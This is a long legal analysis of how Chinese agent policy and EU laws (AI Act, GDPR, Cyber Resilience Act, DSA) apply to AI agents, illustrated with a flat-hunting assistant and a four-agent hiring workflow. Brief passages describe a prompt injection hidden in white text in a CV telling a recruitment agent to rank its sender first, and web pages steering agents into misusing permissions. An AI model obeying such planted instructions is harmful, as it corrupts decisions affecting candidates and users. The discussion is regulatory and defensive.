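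Item 11 grades agents by risk, according to where people use them and what effects they might have. In "sensitive sectors and key industries", the CAC and the sector's own regulator will decide which uses to permit, and can require filing, testing and product recalls. For everyday entertainment and office work, the Opinions rely on companies' self-assessment, reports, platform rules and industry self-regulation. The Opinions do not list the sensitive sectors, but Geopolitechs expects agents in finance, healthcare, government services and the courts to face the stricter treatment. An assistant that finds flats is an everyday consumer product, but if it also transfers a month's rent, it operates at least partly in finance. The Opinions mention bill payment only as something agents should make more convenient.

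The document has little legal force. The law firm Morrison Foerster labels it a "policy framework" in its list of Chinese AI rules. It contains no penalties, and many of its verbs are "explore", "study" and "encourage". Half of its 38 items describe uses the government wants to see, from farming to court work, and in an accompanying explanation the regulator cites a national target of over 70% adoption for agents and similar applications by 2027. Geopolitechs describes the approach as deploying first and governing along the way.

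The Opinions refer to the earlier rules only in general terms. They call for a governance system that fits existing laws, and for filing and testing "in accordance with" them, but do not name the regulations of 2022 and 2023 or the measures issued a month earlier. Item 5 warns against agents that use humanlike techniques to make minors and old people dependent. So the drafters had seen that one product might be both an agent and a humanlike service, but they did not say which duties would then apply.

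The Opinions also do not settle who pays when an agent makes a mistake. Item 13 encourages platforms to set out rights and responsibilities in their rules and user agreements. The nurse's claim over a lost deposit would still depend on the contract with the platform and on general law.

### Identity codes and industry pacts

Some of the detail has since come from standards bodies and industry associations. On 26 June the State Administration for Market Regulation released a national standard on connecting AI agents. Cao (2026), in *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard*, reports that it has seven parts, on topics such as overall architecture, identity codes and tool use, and that it aims to create one identity system for all agents. An identity code does not limit what an agent may do, but it could help a landlord's booking page identify whose software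 is calling, and help an investigator trace a payment afterwards. It would also work the same way whether or not the agent was friendly in manner, which makes the standard unusual among the Chinese documents of 2026.

The pacts respond to item 13's call for self-regulation. In July the China Internet Association published one on how agents collect, process and use personal data. The first to sign included 31 companies, among them Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and Volcengine, ByteDance's cloud business (TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026)). In November a research institute under the industry ministry led 20 founding organisations in a wider convention. According to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026), it has eight commitments, including on trust, interoperability, security and user protection,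 and the signatories accept oversight by industry associations and the public. The eight headline commitments do not include a promise to ask before paying, though it would have fitted easily under user protection. Pacts like these are a large part of the governance intended under item 11 for agents in the lower risk tier.

### An assistant that chats and pays

An assistant can be both a humanlike service and an agent, but only one of the two categories carries enforceable duties. The table compares what each category adds for the flat-hunting assistant. It leaves out the 2022 and 2023 rules and the personal information law, which apply either way.

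| Situation | If it counts as a humanlike service | If it is only an agent |
|---|---|---|
| She talks to it all evening | Reminder every two hours; no fostering of dependence | A general warning about dependence among minors and old people |
| It passes details from their chats to a landlord | Her explicit consent, unless the law provides otherwise | The July pact, if the company signed it |
| It is about to pay a doubtful deposit | The company must step in if it finds that she faces a major loss | It should stay within her authorisation |
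| She tells it to stop | It must stop promptly | She has the final say |
| The company ignores all this | Orders, suspension, fines | No penalty in the policy |

The duty to step in was presumably written for cases like a lonely person sending her savings to a swindler with a chatbot's encouragement, so it produces an odd result in the deposit row. It gives the nurse some binding protection for her money, but only if the assistant has kept her company. A brisk, impersonal assistant can make the same payment without any such duty. The protection is also weak, because it depends on the company noticing the danger, and one month's rent may not be a "major" loss.

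The right to leave also fits badly because an assistant may be partway through a transaction when the user stops it. If it stops the moment the nurse says so, she may have paid a deposit and not yet received the lease. A sensible company would finish or reverse the transaction and tell her what it had done. Article 19 has no provision for this, since a companion that stops talking leaves nothing unfinished.

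A company can easily avoid the stricter category by making its assistant less personable. It can shorten the memory, drop the name and the jokes, and reply to talk of loneliness with a link to a helpline. A flat-hunting tool probably loses little from these changes, and regulators may even have hoped for them. They do nothing about the payments, though, and the July withdrawals suggest that large companies will give up personality before tools.

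Drift is harder to catch because most triggers for a safety assessment are things a company does. If the nurse is still talking to the assistant every night months after finding her flat, the company has not launched or added anything. By then the definition may cover the service, but the company would have to learn this from her conversations, which it is also supposed to keep private.

The government is encouraging the product that most clearly needs both categories. Article 6 of the Humanlike Services Measures promotes companionship for old people, and the agent policy promotes bill payment by agents and low-cost care for the elderly. A talking companion that also pays an old man's electricity bill and orders his medicine is plainly a humanlike service, and Article 31 would bring in the health and finance regulators wherever their own rules apply. Those regulators would decide whether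 passing an instruction to a payment service makes the companion a financial service. If they decide that it doesn't, only item 6, with its three empty boxes, would cover his bill payments.

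## The EU AI Act: deciding whether a general-purpose agent is high-risk

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, bases its heaviest duties on what a system is for. A company that sells software for scoring loan applicants has the same duties whether the software runs on a large language model or on something much simpler. This approach works well for agents in some ways, but the provider (the company that develops a system and puts it on the market) has to settle the purpose before release, while users give a general-purpose agent its purposes afterwards, one request at a time.

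### Agents count as AI systems

Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that can operate with varying levels of autonomy, may adapt after release, and works out from its input how to produce outputs, such as content or decisions, that can influence a physical or virtual environment. The definition doesn't depend on a particular technique. Nannini and colleagues find that agents fit each part of it. Their autonomy ranges from asking before every step to never asking, their memory is a form of adaptation, and they influence their environment when they send an email or edit a database.

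The European Commission does not treat agents as a separate category. It says that an agent normally contains a general-purpose model and that its interface makes the whole an AI system. It considers the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities particularly relevant to agents. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as "only preliminary".

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added the words "Agentic AI" to the Act. They appear in a new list of codes that outside assessment bodies use to state which systems they are competent to check. One code is for emerging technologies that no other code covers, "including Agentic AI". The amendment doesn't define the term, and the code doesn't change the duties that apply to an agent.

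### Two routes to high-risk status

The Act imposes few or no duties for most AI systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview page describes four levels of risk, with nine banned practices at the top and the high-risk class just below. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, keep logs, make human oversight possible, ensure suitable accuracy and robustness, and show that the system complies before they sell it.

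Under Article 6(1) and Annex I, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party assessment. The 2026 amendment narrowed the term "safety component" to exclude software that only adds convenience or automates a routine, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. An agent that decides whether a lift may keep running is a safety component, but one that only answers questions about the lift's service history probably isn't.

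General-purpose agents are more likely to meet Article 6(2) and Annex III, which list uses in eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment, including access to self-employment
- essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- justice and democratic processes

A system in one of these areas qualifies under Annex III only if it serves a use that the annex names, and the list of uses is exhaustive. Under essential services, for example, the annex names decisions on public benefits, creditworthiness, the pricing of life and health insurance, and the handling of emergency calls, but not renting out a flat.

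### The purpose of a product that does anything

Article 3(12) defines the intended purpose as the use that the provider intends, judged by its instructions, advertising, statements and technical documentation. The provider must assess this purpose before putting the system on the market, so the system's class does not depend on whether anyone has used it yet. This is easy for a program that only screens CVs, but an agent with a browser and a mailbox can rank job applicants, mark homework or sort asylum papers without any change to its code. If the provider has never mentioned hiring, one could argue that an employer who uses the agent to rank applicants is using it for a purpose the provider never intended. One could also argue that the provider sold it for any task, including ranking applicants.

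The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that, for this reason, organisations regularly ask whether Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT and similar products are high-risk. The firm answers that users define the intended purpose by choosing the specific use, and that a user who chooses a high-risk use may take on the provider's duties. This answer fits how people work with such products better than it fits Article 3(12), which refers to the provider's intention. Gardhouse and colleagues considered it unsettled whether an authority could look past the provider's description to how people use an agent.

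The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) interpret Article 6 and give examples for each listed use. Paragraph 12 covers general-purpose systems and other systems with several purposes. An authority would first read everything the provider has written about the product, including the contract, usage policy and sales material. If these present the system as useful across many contexts and functions, the authority would check whether they consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses. If they don't, its intended purpose includes the high-risk uses and the system is high-risk, particularly if such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what it can do.

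A disclaimer alone would not keep the agent out of the high-risk category. If the terms of service forbid using it for hiring but the website shows a recruiter ranking candidates with it, the exclusion fails. The provider must state limits clearly and concretely, and keep them consistent across all its materials.

In practice, a provider that says nothing about hiring is worse off than one that forbids it everywhere. I expect most makers of general agents to write the exclusions, because a few consistent paragraphs cost far less than full compliance.

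A maker can exclude a high-risk use in its terms without changing the product. Paragraph 12 doesn't require the agent to refuse to rank CVs, so an agent can stay outside the high-risk class even if it readily ranks them in breach of its maker's terms. The exclusion still has some value because it warns customers and helps shift responsibility to an employer who ignores it.

A provider could also argue in court that paragraph 12 merges two concepts the Act keeps separate, intended purpose and "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The Act defines such misuse as use outside the intended purpose, yet the Commission uses foreseeability to help establish what that purpose is. The Commission could reply that a use is not misuse if the provider's own materials leave it open. This seems the better argument, but the guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle the point.

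### Linked agents and the exception for minor tasks

Paragraph 75 of the draft stops companies from avoiding the high-risk class by dividing a sensitive job among smaller programs. The European Commission treats several AI systems as a single system when they form part of a larger one and their joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person. It applies the same rule to agents that coordinate their actions, if those actions together serve a high-risk purpose. The law firm Arthur Cox also reads the rule as a guard against circumvention. The rule doesn't cover functions that are genuinely separable and don't feed into the decision.

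Adding a person to the process does not change a system's classification either. Under paragraph 70, human involvement cannot alter a system's purpose, and the Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

A provider can still rely on Article 6(3), which exempts a system with a listed use if it does one of four things:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
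- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
- It prepares for an assessment that someone else will make.

The Commission reads all four conditions for the exception narrowly. Software that sorts school applications by the grade applied for is exempt, but software that labels documents "useful" or "less useful" is not, because the label is already a judgement. A specific recommendation on a case does not count as preparatory, even if an official makes the final decision. A system that profiles people, meaning it automatically evaluates their personal characteristics, can never use the exception. The provider decides for itself whether its system qualifies, records its reasons and registers the system in an EU database.

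Agents will rarely qualify for the exception. An agent that remembers a person's history and adapts its next step to it is often close to profiling, and one that plans a whole task usually does more than preparatory work. Paragraph 90 also denies the exception to any system that is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems". Read literally, this would cover any small component of an agentic system, even one that didn't affect the decision. Paragraph 75 has a sensible limit that paragraph 90 lacks, but the cross-reference meant to link them points to paragraph 72, which covers something else. The final text will probably need to correct this.

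### A hiring workflow split among four agents

Suppose an employer uses four agents to fill a post. Point 4(a) of Annex III lists recruitment, and the draft gives examples similar to each agent's job.

| Agent | Alone | Linked to the others |
|---|---|---|
| Writer: drafts the advertisement from duties and qualifications that a recruiter has set | Exempt, as a narrow procedural task | Part of the high-risk system if the scorer measures applicants against its text |
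| Sorter: puts CVs into one format and degrees into standard categories | Exempt, as preparation | Loses the exemption, because its table feeds the scores |
| Scorer: rates and ranks the applicants | High-risk | High-risk |
| Scheduler: offers interview times to people the recruiter has chosen | Probably outside | Outside if genuinely separable; inside on a literal reading of paragraph 90 |

The recruiter's freedom to overrule the scorer makes no difference. If 200 people apply and the recruiter reads only the top ten CVs, the ranking has in effect rejected the other 190. Splitting the scorer into several agents makes no difference either. One agent could rate experience, another could rate education, and a third could add up the scores and sort the list. Each task would look minor, but together the agents would still decide whose CV the recruiter opens.

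The writing agent is the one most likely to become high-risk. If the recruiter stops supplying the qualifications and asks the agent to work them out from a short description of the job, the Commission no longer considers the exemption available. That change might be one sentence in a prompt. The treatment is stricter because the choice of qualifications affects who can succeed, and an agent that learned from past hiring decisions may repeat the biases in them.

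This rule works well when somebody designs the combination in advance, but less well when the employer gives one agent the goal "fill this post" and lets it choose the others as it goes. The provider has to classify a system before release, but in this case the combination does not exist until the agent assembles it. The employer should probably be held responsible because it set the goal, although the draft does not address the case.

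### Who becomes the provider

Under Article 25, another company takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one that remains high-risk, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk. An employer seems to meet the last condition if it uses a general-purpose agent to rank job applicants when the vendor has clearly excluded that use. It is less clear whether a recruiter who once pastes a few CVs into a chatbot has also changed its purpose. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

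The 2026 amendment rewrote the original provider's duties. The original provider stops being the provider of that specific system, but it must give the new provider adequate technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and allow access for testing. It can now be fined for breaching these duties. Gardhouse and colleagues think the duty to cooperate partly solves the problem that a model's developer can't foresee every risk that arises once someone has connected the model to particular tools.

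But the duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system is not to become high-risk. Under paragraph 12, a careful vendor will already have written this exclusion, so the same few sentences keep it out of the high-risk class and free it from having to help anyone who ignores them. An employer that goes ahead must then prove that an agent it didn't build, and may be unable to inspect, complies with the Act. Article 25(4) separately requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, without the same exception, but a vendor that has forbidden the use has little reason to sign one.

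One can defend this result as a deterrent, because it pushes employers towards vendors that sell hiring tools openly and accept the duties. But it deters only employers who know the rule, and a small firm that starts using its general agent to read CVs may not realise that it has become a provider under EU law.

### The draft's status and the new dates

The guidelines were still a draft when the consultation closed on 23 July 2026. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that adoption was planned for the end of 2026, and no final version appears to have come out by early December.

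The amendment also gives companies more time. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for Annex III systems were due to apply, and postponed those duties to 2 December 2027. It postponed the duties for systems in Annex I products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The main reason was a shortage of technical standards, which tell companies how to meet the Act's general requirements. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still working on the rest.

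The delay also matters for agents because a high-risk system already on the market when the duties start stays outside them until its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. This rule suits a product that stays the same for years, but a hiring agent released in November 2027 may have a new underlying model and several new tools by the following spring, and the amendment doesn't specify which of those changes would be significant.

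### The flat-hunting assistant

The assistant from the Chinese cases mostly stays out of the high-risk class in the EU, because helping a tenant find a home is not a listed use. It has been subject to transparency duties since August 2026. A few small additions would make it high-risk.

| What the assistant does | Listed in Annex III? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Searches for flats and ranks them | No | Little |
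| Chats with the nurse about her worries | Not if she types | Inferring her mood from her voice |
| Writes to landlords and phones them | No | Inferring the landlord's mood from his voice |
| Books viewings and pays the deposit | No | Nothing in the current list |
| Finds someone to move her furniture | Possibly | Ranking self-employed movers |
| Ranks applicants for a letting agency | Not as such | Judging whether they are creditworthy |

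Whether the chatting in the table's row is high-risk depends on how the assistant learns about her feelings. The Act's emotion recognition category requires biometric data, which includes features of the voice but not the meaning of written words. A spoken version of the assistant designed to detect anxiety from her voice would therefore be high-risk, while a typed version that responded to the same worries would not. Chinese regulators instead look at whether the emotional interaction is sustained, regardless of its form.

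Finding movers for the nurse's furniture is a less obvious case. One of the Commission's examples is a platform that helps consumers find self-employed people for tasks and ranks them, which counts as recruitment because the ranking affects their access to work. An assistant that picked three movers for the nurse would be doing much the same thing. The Commission would exclude software that compares offers rather than people, provided it doesn't in effect select the person, but if each mover sends one quote, choosing a quote is nearly the same as choosing a mover. The company might quickly add this feature without realising that it could bring the assistant under the rules on employment.

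The letting agency's use of the assistant matters more to the nurse. Private letting is not a listed use, even if the agency uses the assistant to rank applicants. But ranking them by estimated ability to pay could arguably count as evaluating creditworthiness, which is a listed use. The agency would then take over the provider's duties because it had changed the assistant's purpose. An agency that ranked applicants by the tone of their messages would probably fall outside the high-risk rules, even though its method is worse.

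The product's label can also matter more than the task. If the nurse uses a general agent sold for any task, with no exclusions, paragraph 12 makes that agent high-risk, but the dedicated assistant doing the same search is not. Her deposit is equally at risk with either. She might benefit from the duty of human oversight that applies to the general agent, since it would give a regulator some basis for asking for a confirmation step. No high-risk duty covers a payment made by the dedicated assistant, which leaves the same gap as in China.

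### Does the Act fit agents?

Nannini and colleagues think lawmakers deliberately did not mention agents in the Act, choosing a functional definition that would not need revising with every new design. In their view, an agent's duties depend on its domain, the actions it takes and whose rights those actions affect. They therefore advise providers to begin with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people, instead of debating its architecture.

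Gardhouse and colleagues object that the duties for high-risk systems assume a fixed product. Article 15 requires these systems to reach a suitable level of accuracy and to state it in the instructions, which makes sense for a credit score that can be compared with later defaults. But an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance, one of their examples, has to balance efficiency, fairness and local policy, so no single answer is correct. They also describe an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and adjusted its stock competently, but sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version did better in Anthropic's offices, then lost more than $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal. A single accuracy figure would probably not have warned a buyer about these failures.

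The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because they concentrate on different stages. Nannini and colleagues are right about coverage, since the Commission brought linked agents into the recruitment category by interpretation, without a new legal definition, and the four-agent workflow is easier to classify under the Act than it would be under a statute that named each technology. Gardhouse and colleagues are right that problems start after release, when an agent picks its own partners or a customer gives it a new job. Nannini and colleagues concede much of this, concluding that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways its provider cannot trace.

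The Commission reviews Annex III every year and can add uses within its eight areas without new legislation. It could add private tenant screening to the essential services area if the evidence supported it. A rule that any agent must ask before it pays would be harder to add this way, because Annex III lists systems by purpose, and an agent could make a payment for almost any purpose.

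## EU laws beside the AI Act: a recruitment agent and ChatGPT search

An AI agent that falls under the AI Act usually also has to comply with EU laws on privacy, software security and liability. A recruitment agent triggers these laws through its individual actions. ChatGPT's search feature came under the strictest rules of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries, because of its type of service and number of users.

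### The recruitment agent's actions

Nannini and colleagues sort agents into nine types by the work they do: customer service, recruitment, coding, finance, sales, research, IT operations, healthcare and personal assistance. Most share one design, but their legal obligations differ widely. The AI Act requires only transparency for an agent that summarises meeting notes. An agent that suggests diagnoses is a medical device, and one that repairs an energy company's control systems falls under NIS2, a directive on the cybersecurity of essential services. Almost every type handles personal data, so the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, nearly always applies.

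The recruitment agent in their mapping screens CVs, ranks candidates, questions some of them by chat, books interviews and drafts rejection emails. Suppose an employer buys one from a software company and lets it send the emails without approval.

| What the agent does | Laws it sets off | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Reads CVs | GDPR; AI Act, Annex III | A lawful basis for using the data; risk management and logs |
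| Reads candidates' replies in a mailbox | GDPR; ePrivacy Directive | Keep messages confidential |
| Ranks candidates | AI Act, Annex III; perhaps GDPR Article 22 | Bias checks; human oversight |
| Questions candidates by chat | The same, plus AI Act Article 50 | Tell them that they are talking to an AI |
| Books interviews | GDPR | Use only the data that the booking needs |
| Sends rejections | GDPR Article 22; probably AI Act Article 50 | Let candidates contest the decision |
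| Runs as installed software | Cyber Resilience Act | Secure design; reports of vulnerabilities |
| Causes injury or damage through a defect | Product Liability Directive | Compensation without proof of fault |

Because the recruitment agent ranks candidates, the whole product is high-risk under the AI Act. From December 2027, the Act's heaviest duties will therefore also apply to its harmless task of booking interviews.

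Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human involvement as an example. An employer may still automate the decision if the law authorises it, the candidate explicitly consents, or it is necessary for a contract with the candidate. An employer relying on consent or a contract must let the candidate ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result.

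A recruiter's involvement doesn't change the agent's class under the AI Act, but it takes a hiring decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR if the recruiter really makes the decision. Merely clicking "approve" probably isn't enough. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score was itself an automated decision where a lender relied heavily on it. The same reasoning seems to fit an employer who reads only the top ten of 200 ranked CVs, although the court was not considering recruitment.

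Article 50 of the AI Act clearly covers the chat, because the candidate is talking to software and may not know it. Nannini and colleagues think the duty to disclose also extends to people who receive an agent's emails. That is sensible for a personal message, though disclosure would make less difference in a standard rejection.

The new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers of defective software strictly liable. It will help few rejected candidates, because it compensates only injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. According to its preamble, discrimination or purely financial loss does not by itself create liability. This casts doubt on an example in Nannini and colleagues, in which a client loses money after a financial agent gives advice based on stale data. A candidate whom the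 agent rejected because of her age would have to rely on discrimination law and her right to compensation under the GDPR.

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for "products with digital elements", which include standalone software that connects to a device or network. The Act covers an agent that the employer installs on its computers but may not cover one that runs purely as a web service, though the recruiter might not notice the difference. Since 11 September 2026, makers of covered products have had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a vulnerability in them. The remaining requirements apply from 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's duties for recruitment systems.

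### Duplicates, conflicts and duties met once

Security is the duty a company can most easily meet for several laws at once. The AI Act, the GDPR and the Cyber Resilience Act all require it, and a high-risk system that satisfies the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements is treated as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement too. The technical work also overlaps. Nannini and colleagues argue that a written instruction to the model, such as not to delete files, isn't a security control, because the model may ignore it. The company should instead remove the tool's ability to delete files. Similarly, a recruitment agent that only needs to read the applicant database should have a read-only connection.

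One carefully written notice can also give candidates most of the information they have a right to. The AI Act requires the employer to tell them that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them, and the GDPR requires the employer to explain how it uses their data and whether it automates the decision. The impact assessments overlap too, because the AI Act expects the employer to use the provider's documentation for its GDPR data protection impact assessment.

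Reports of incidents are harder to combine because different companies may have to report different facts about the same event. If an intruder exploits a flaw in the installed agent and copies 5,000 CVs, the software company must warn cybersecurity authorities within 24 hours, and the employer normally has 72 hours to notify the data protection authority. If the employer is a bank, the EU's rules on financial firms' digital resilience may require another report. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a single entry point for several such reports.

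Some duties are in tension. The AI Act requires logs detailed enough to reconstruct why the agent ranked a candidate low, whereas the GDPR requires the employer to keep no more personal data than it needs. The right to erasure doesn't apply to data that another law requires the employer to keep, which partly resolves the tension. But this exception covers only the logs the law requires, so a company can't keep every chat forever in case it becomes useful.

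Testing for bias raises a similar problem. To find out whether the ranking disadvantages an ethnic minority, the provider may need to know candidates' ethnicity, which the GDPR generally forbids it to process. The AI Act makes an exception for detecting and correcting bias, subject to safeguards such as limits on reuse, so in this case the legislature settled the conflict in the Act itself.

Human approval of rejections could satisfy several laws at once. A rejection email can't be taken back, and Nannini and colleagues conclude that reviewing an irreversible action afterwards isn't enough if it leaves an unacceptable risk to someone's rights. They would pause only the steps that depend on the pending decision, so the agent could keep booking interviews with the strongest candidates while the recruiter decided whom to reject.

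The Spanish data protection authority reached a similar result under the GDPR. In February 2026 guidance, which Nannini and colleagues summarise, it advised that an agent should not, without human oversight, combine untrusted input, sensitive data and autonomous action that affects people. The recruitment agent combines all three without oversight by default. Any applicant can send it a document, and one might hide an instruction in white text telling the agent to rank them first.

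Approval only helps if the recruiter has enough time and information to disagree. Nannini and colleagues cite the legal scholar Fink's warning that the human overseer may become a "liability sponge" who takes the blame for failures they could not realistically have prevented. A recruiter who has to approve 190 rejections in one morning is in roughly this position.

### When an agent changes while it runs

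The recruitment agent may also change after the employer buys it. Article 3(23) of the AI Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. A system modified in this way needs a new assessment. For recruitment systems, the provider normally does this itself, without an outside inspector, so the burden is mostly work and delay.

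Nannini and colleagues divide changes during use into three kinds:

- Adaptation that the provider anticipated, tested and documented, such as choosing among listed tools or using information from earlier in a session. This is not a substantial modification.
- Continued learning, in which the company updates the model itself using data from deployment. This may be one if the original assessment did not cover it.
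- Emergent drift, in which the agent finds unforeseen uses for its tools, or its stored memory gradually alters how it works. This is the hardest to classify, because nobody decided to change anything.

Suppose the recruitment agent remembers which of its rankings the recruiter overrules. When the provider assesses it in March, the agent shortlists 20% of the men who apply and 19% of the women. By September it shortlists 20% of the men and 12% of the women. The agent may have learned a bias from the recruiter's corrections, or the September applicants may have different qualifications.

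The provider can tell whether the agent or the applicants changed if it saved the agent's state in March, including its tools, memory and permissions. It runs the September applications through the saved version. If that version shortlists 19% of the women, the agent has changed, and if it shortlists 12%, the applicants have. In practice the provider would repeat the test several times, because a language model's answers vary. If the agent has changed in a way the provider did not plan for, and the change breaches the Act's requirements on bias, it is a substantial modification even though no programmer touched the code.

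Nannini and colleagues therefore recommend that companies treat an agent's running state like a version of software, with regular snapshots, continuous comparison with the behaviour the provider originally assessed, automatic alarms and a written procedure for deciding when a change is significant. A provider without such records cannot trace drift, so Nannini and colleagues conclude that some high-risk agents cannot meet the Act's requirements. Because of the postponement, those requirements will apply to recruitment agents only from December 2027.

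Their reasoning still looks sound, because a provider can't show that a system meets a standard if it can't tell whether the system is still the one it tested. But it leaves open how much drift is too much. Under the European Commission's product-safety guidance, the questions are whether an update changed a product's functions or performance unexpectedly, whether the hazard changed or grew, and whether someone then made the product available again. These questions work for a dated software patch, but an agent's memory changes a little every day without anyone selling the agent again.

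It is also unclear who made the change. One could argue that the recruiter's corrections did, which would make the employer the provider, but that would be harsh on an employer that used the feature as instructed. A better reading would hold the software company responsible for a memory it designed to learn from users, unless the employer went beyond the documented limits.

The snapshots create a new conflict with the GDPR. If a candidate successfully asks the company to erase her personal data from the agent's memory, the company can no longer reproduce the agent's old state exactly. The Spanish guidance calls for separate memory for each purpose and user, with strict retention periods. A company could reduce the problem by storing general preferences separately from candidates' details, but it would have to build the agent that way from the start.

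### A browser standard that leaves out agents

Nannini and colleagues also report a case where AI agents escape a technical standard. ETSI, a European standards body, is drafting a security standard for browsers under the Cyber Resilience Act. By April 2026, its working group had agreed to exclude browsers with AI agent functions, such as Perplexity's Comet. It reasoned that standards should reflect established good practice, and that the technology was too new and changing too quickly for any to exist.

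The law still applies to these browsers, but their makers lose the presumption of conformity, which lets a company prove compliance by following an official standard. The law classes browsers as "important" products, whose makers can assess their own work only if they follow a harmonised standard or an approved equivalent. Otherwise an outside body must do it. A company that adds an agent to its browser may therefore face a stricter procedure with less guidance on how to pass it. It might try to avoid this by selling a plain browser and offering the agent as a separate extension, but a user who is logged in to her bank would face much the same risk.

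None of the 26 product-category standards covers AI agents as such. The general standards deal with familiar problems such as access control and encryption, but not with malicious instructions in a web page that make an agent misuse its permissions. The AI Act's cybersecurity standard should address some of this problem, but a different committee is writing it on a different timetable. The ETSI group's caution is defensible because a premature standard could make poor practice official, but it leaves the riskier browser without a standard.

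A wider gap concerns harm unrelated to hacking. The EU's general product safety law probably doesn't cover software that isn't part of a physical product. The Cyber Resilience Act requires only security, and the flat-hunting assistant could be secure and still pay a deposit to a swindler. Nannini and colleagues find that if an agent isn't high-risk, no EU safety regime requires its maker to ensure in advance that it won't harm people in normal use.

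### ChatGPT search and the 45-million line

The Digital Services Act classifies services before it assigns duties. A hosting service stores information that users provide, at their request. An online platform is a hosting service that also spreads this information to the public, as a social network does. An online search engine lets people search, in principle, all websites for any subject, and returns results in any format. The flat-hunting assistant would probably not count as a search engine, because it searches only listing sites.

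The heaviest duties apply once the European Commission designates a platform or search engine with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU as "very large". The company must assess and reduce systemic risks, including those to elections, minors and mental health. It must also pay for independent audits, publish a repository of advertisements and give approved researchers access to data. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

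OpenAI publishes a separate user figure for ChatGPT search. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* gives 11.2 million for October 2024 and 41.3 million for the six months to March 2025, just under the DSA threshold. Six months later the figure was 120.4 million, and in April 2026 OpenAI reported about 159 million. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives the latest figure, 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September 2026, which is more than four times the threshold. OpenAI calculates these numbers itself, and according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026), the Commission publishes them without endorsing the method. By the same kind of count, Google Search has 364 million users and Microsoft's Bing 119 million.

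The European Commission added ChatGPT to the DSA's list of very large search engines on 31 August 2026, ten months after OpenAI reported passing the user threshold. *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it answers users' prompts, including by searching the web. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties. The Commission can now investigate the functions behind the service and "any related system".

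### Only the search, or the whole assistant?

ChatGPT decides when to search the web. In *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, Stan (2026) gives the example of a user who asks which candidates are standing in a local election, gets an answer based on live pages, and then asks whom to vote for. The first exchange should fall under the DSA, but the second may not, even though misinformation could do more harm there. The user would see no boundary between the two.

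The legal scholar Joan Barata raised the narrow view in October 2025, before the decision, in Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA. What Does That Mean?* He argued that only some of ChatGPT's features are strictly search, and that a tool for finding pages differs from one that delivers elaborate answers, even if it starts with a search. There are precedents for covering part of a product. The Commission designated Snapchat for its social network but not its messages, and WhatsApp because of its public Channels.

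Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) make the broadest case in *Between search and platform*, arguing that ChatGPT does a search engine's job even without web access, since it answers open questions from patterns learned from much of the internet. They would count every ChatGPT user towards the threshold because the system itself determines when to search, and they cite an estimate that it does so for 46% of prompts. They also rely on the AI Act's preamble, which says that a chatbot that searches the web and combines the results into one answer can be an online search engine.

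That passage supports coverage of the answers ChatGPT writes from search results, which answers part of Barata's objection. It gives much less support for covering the other 54% of prompts. If answering from memory were enough, an offline encyclopaedia program would also count as a search engine. The DSA's definition requires a search of websites, and its rule for counting users refers to information the service has indexed.

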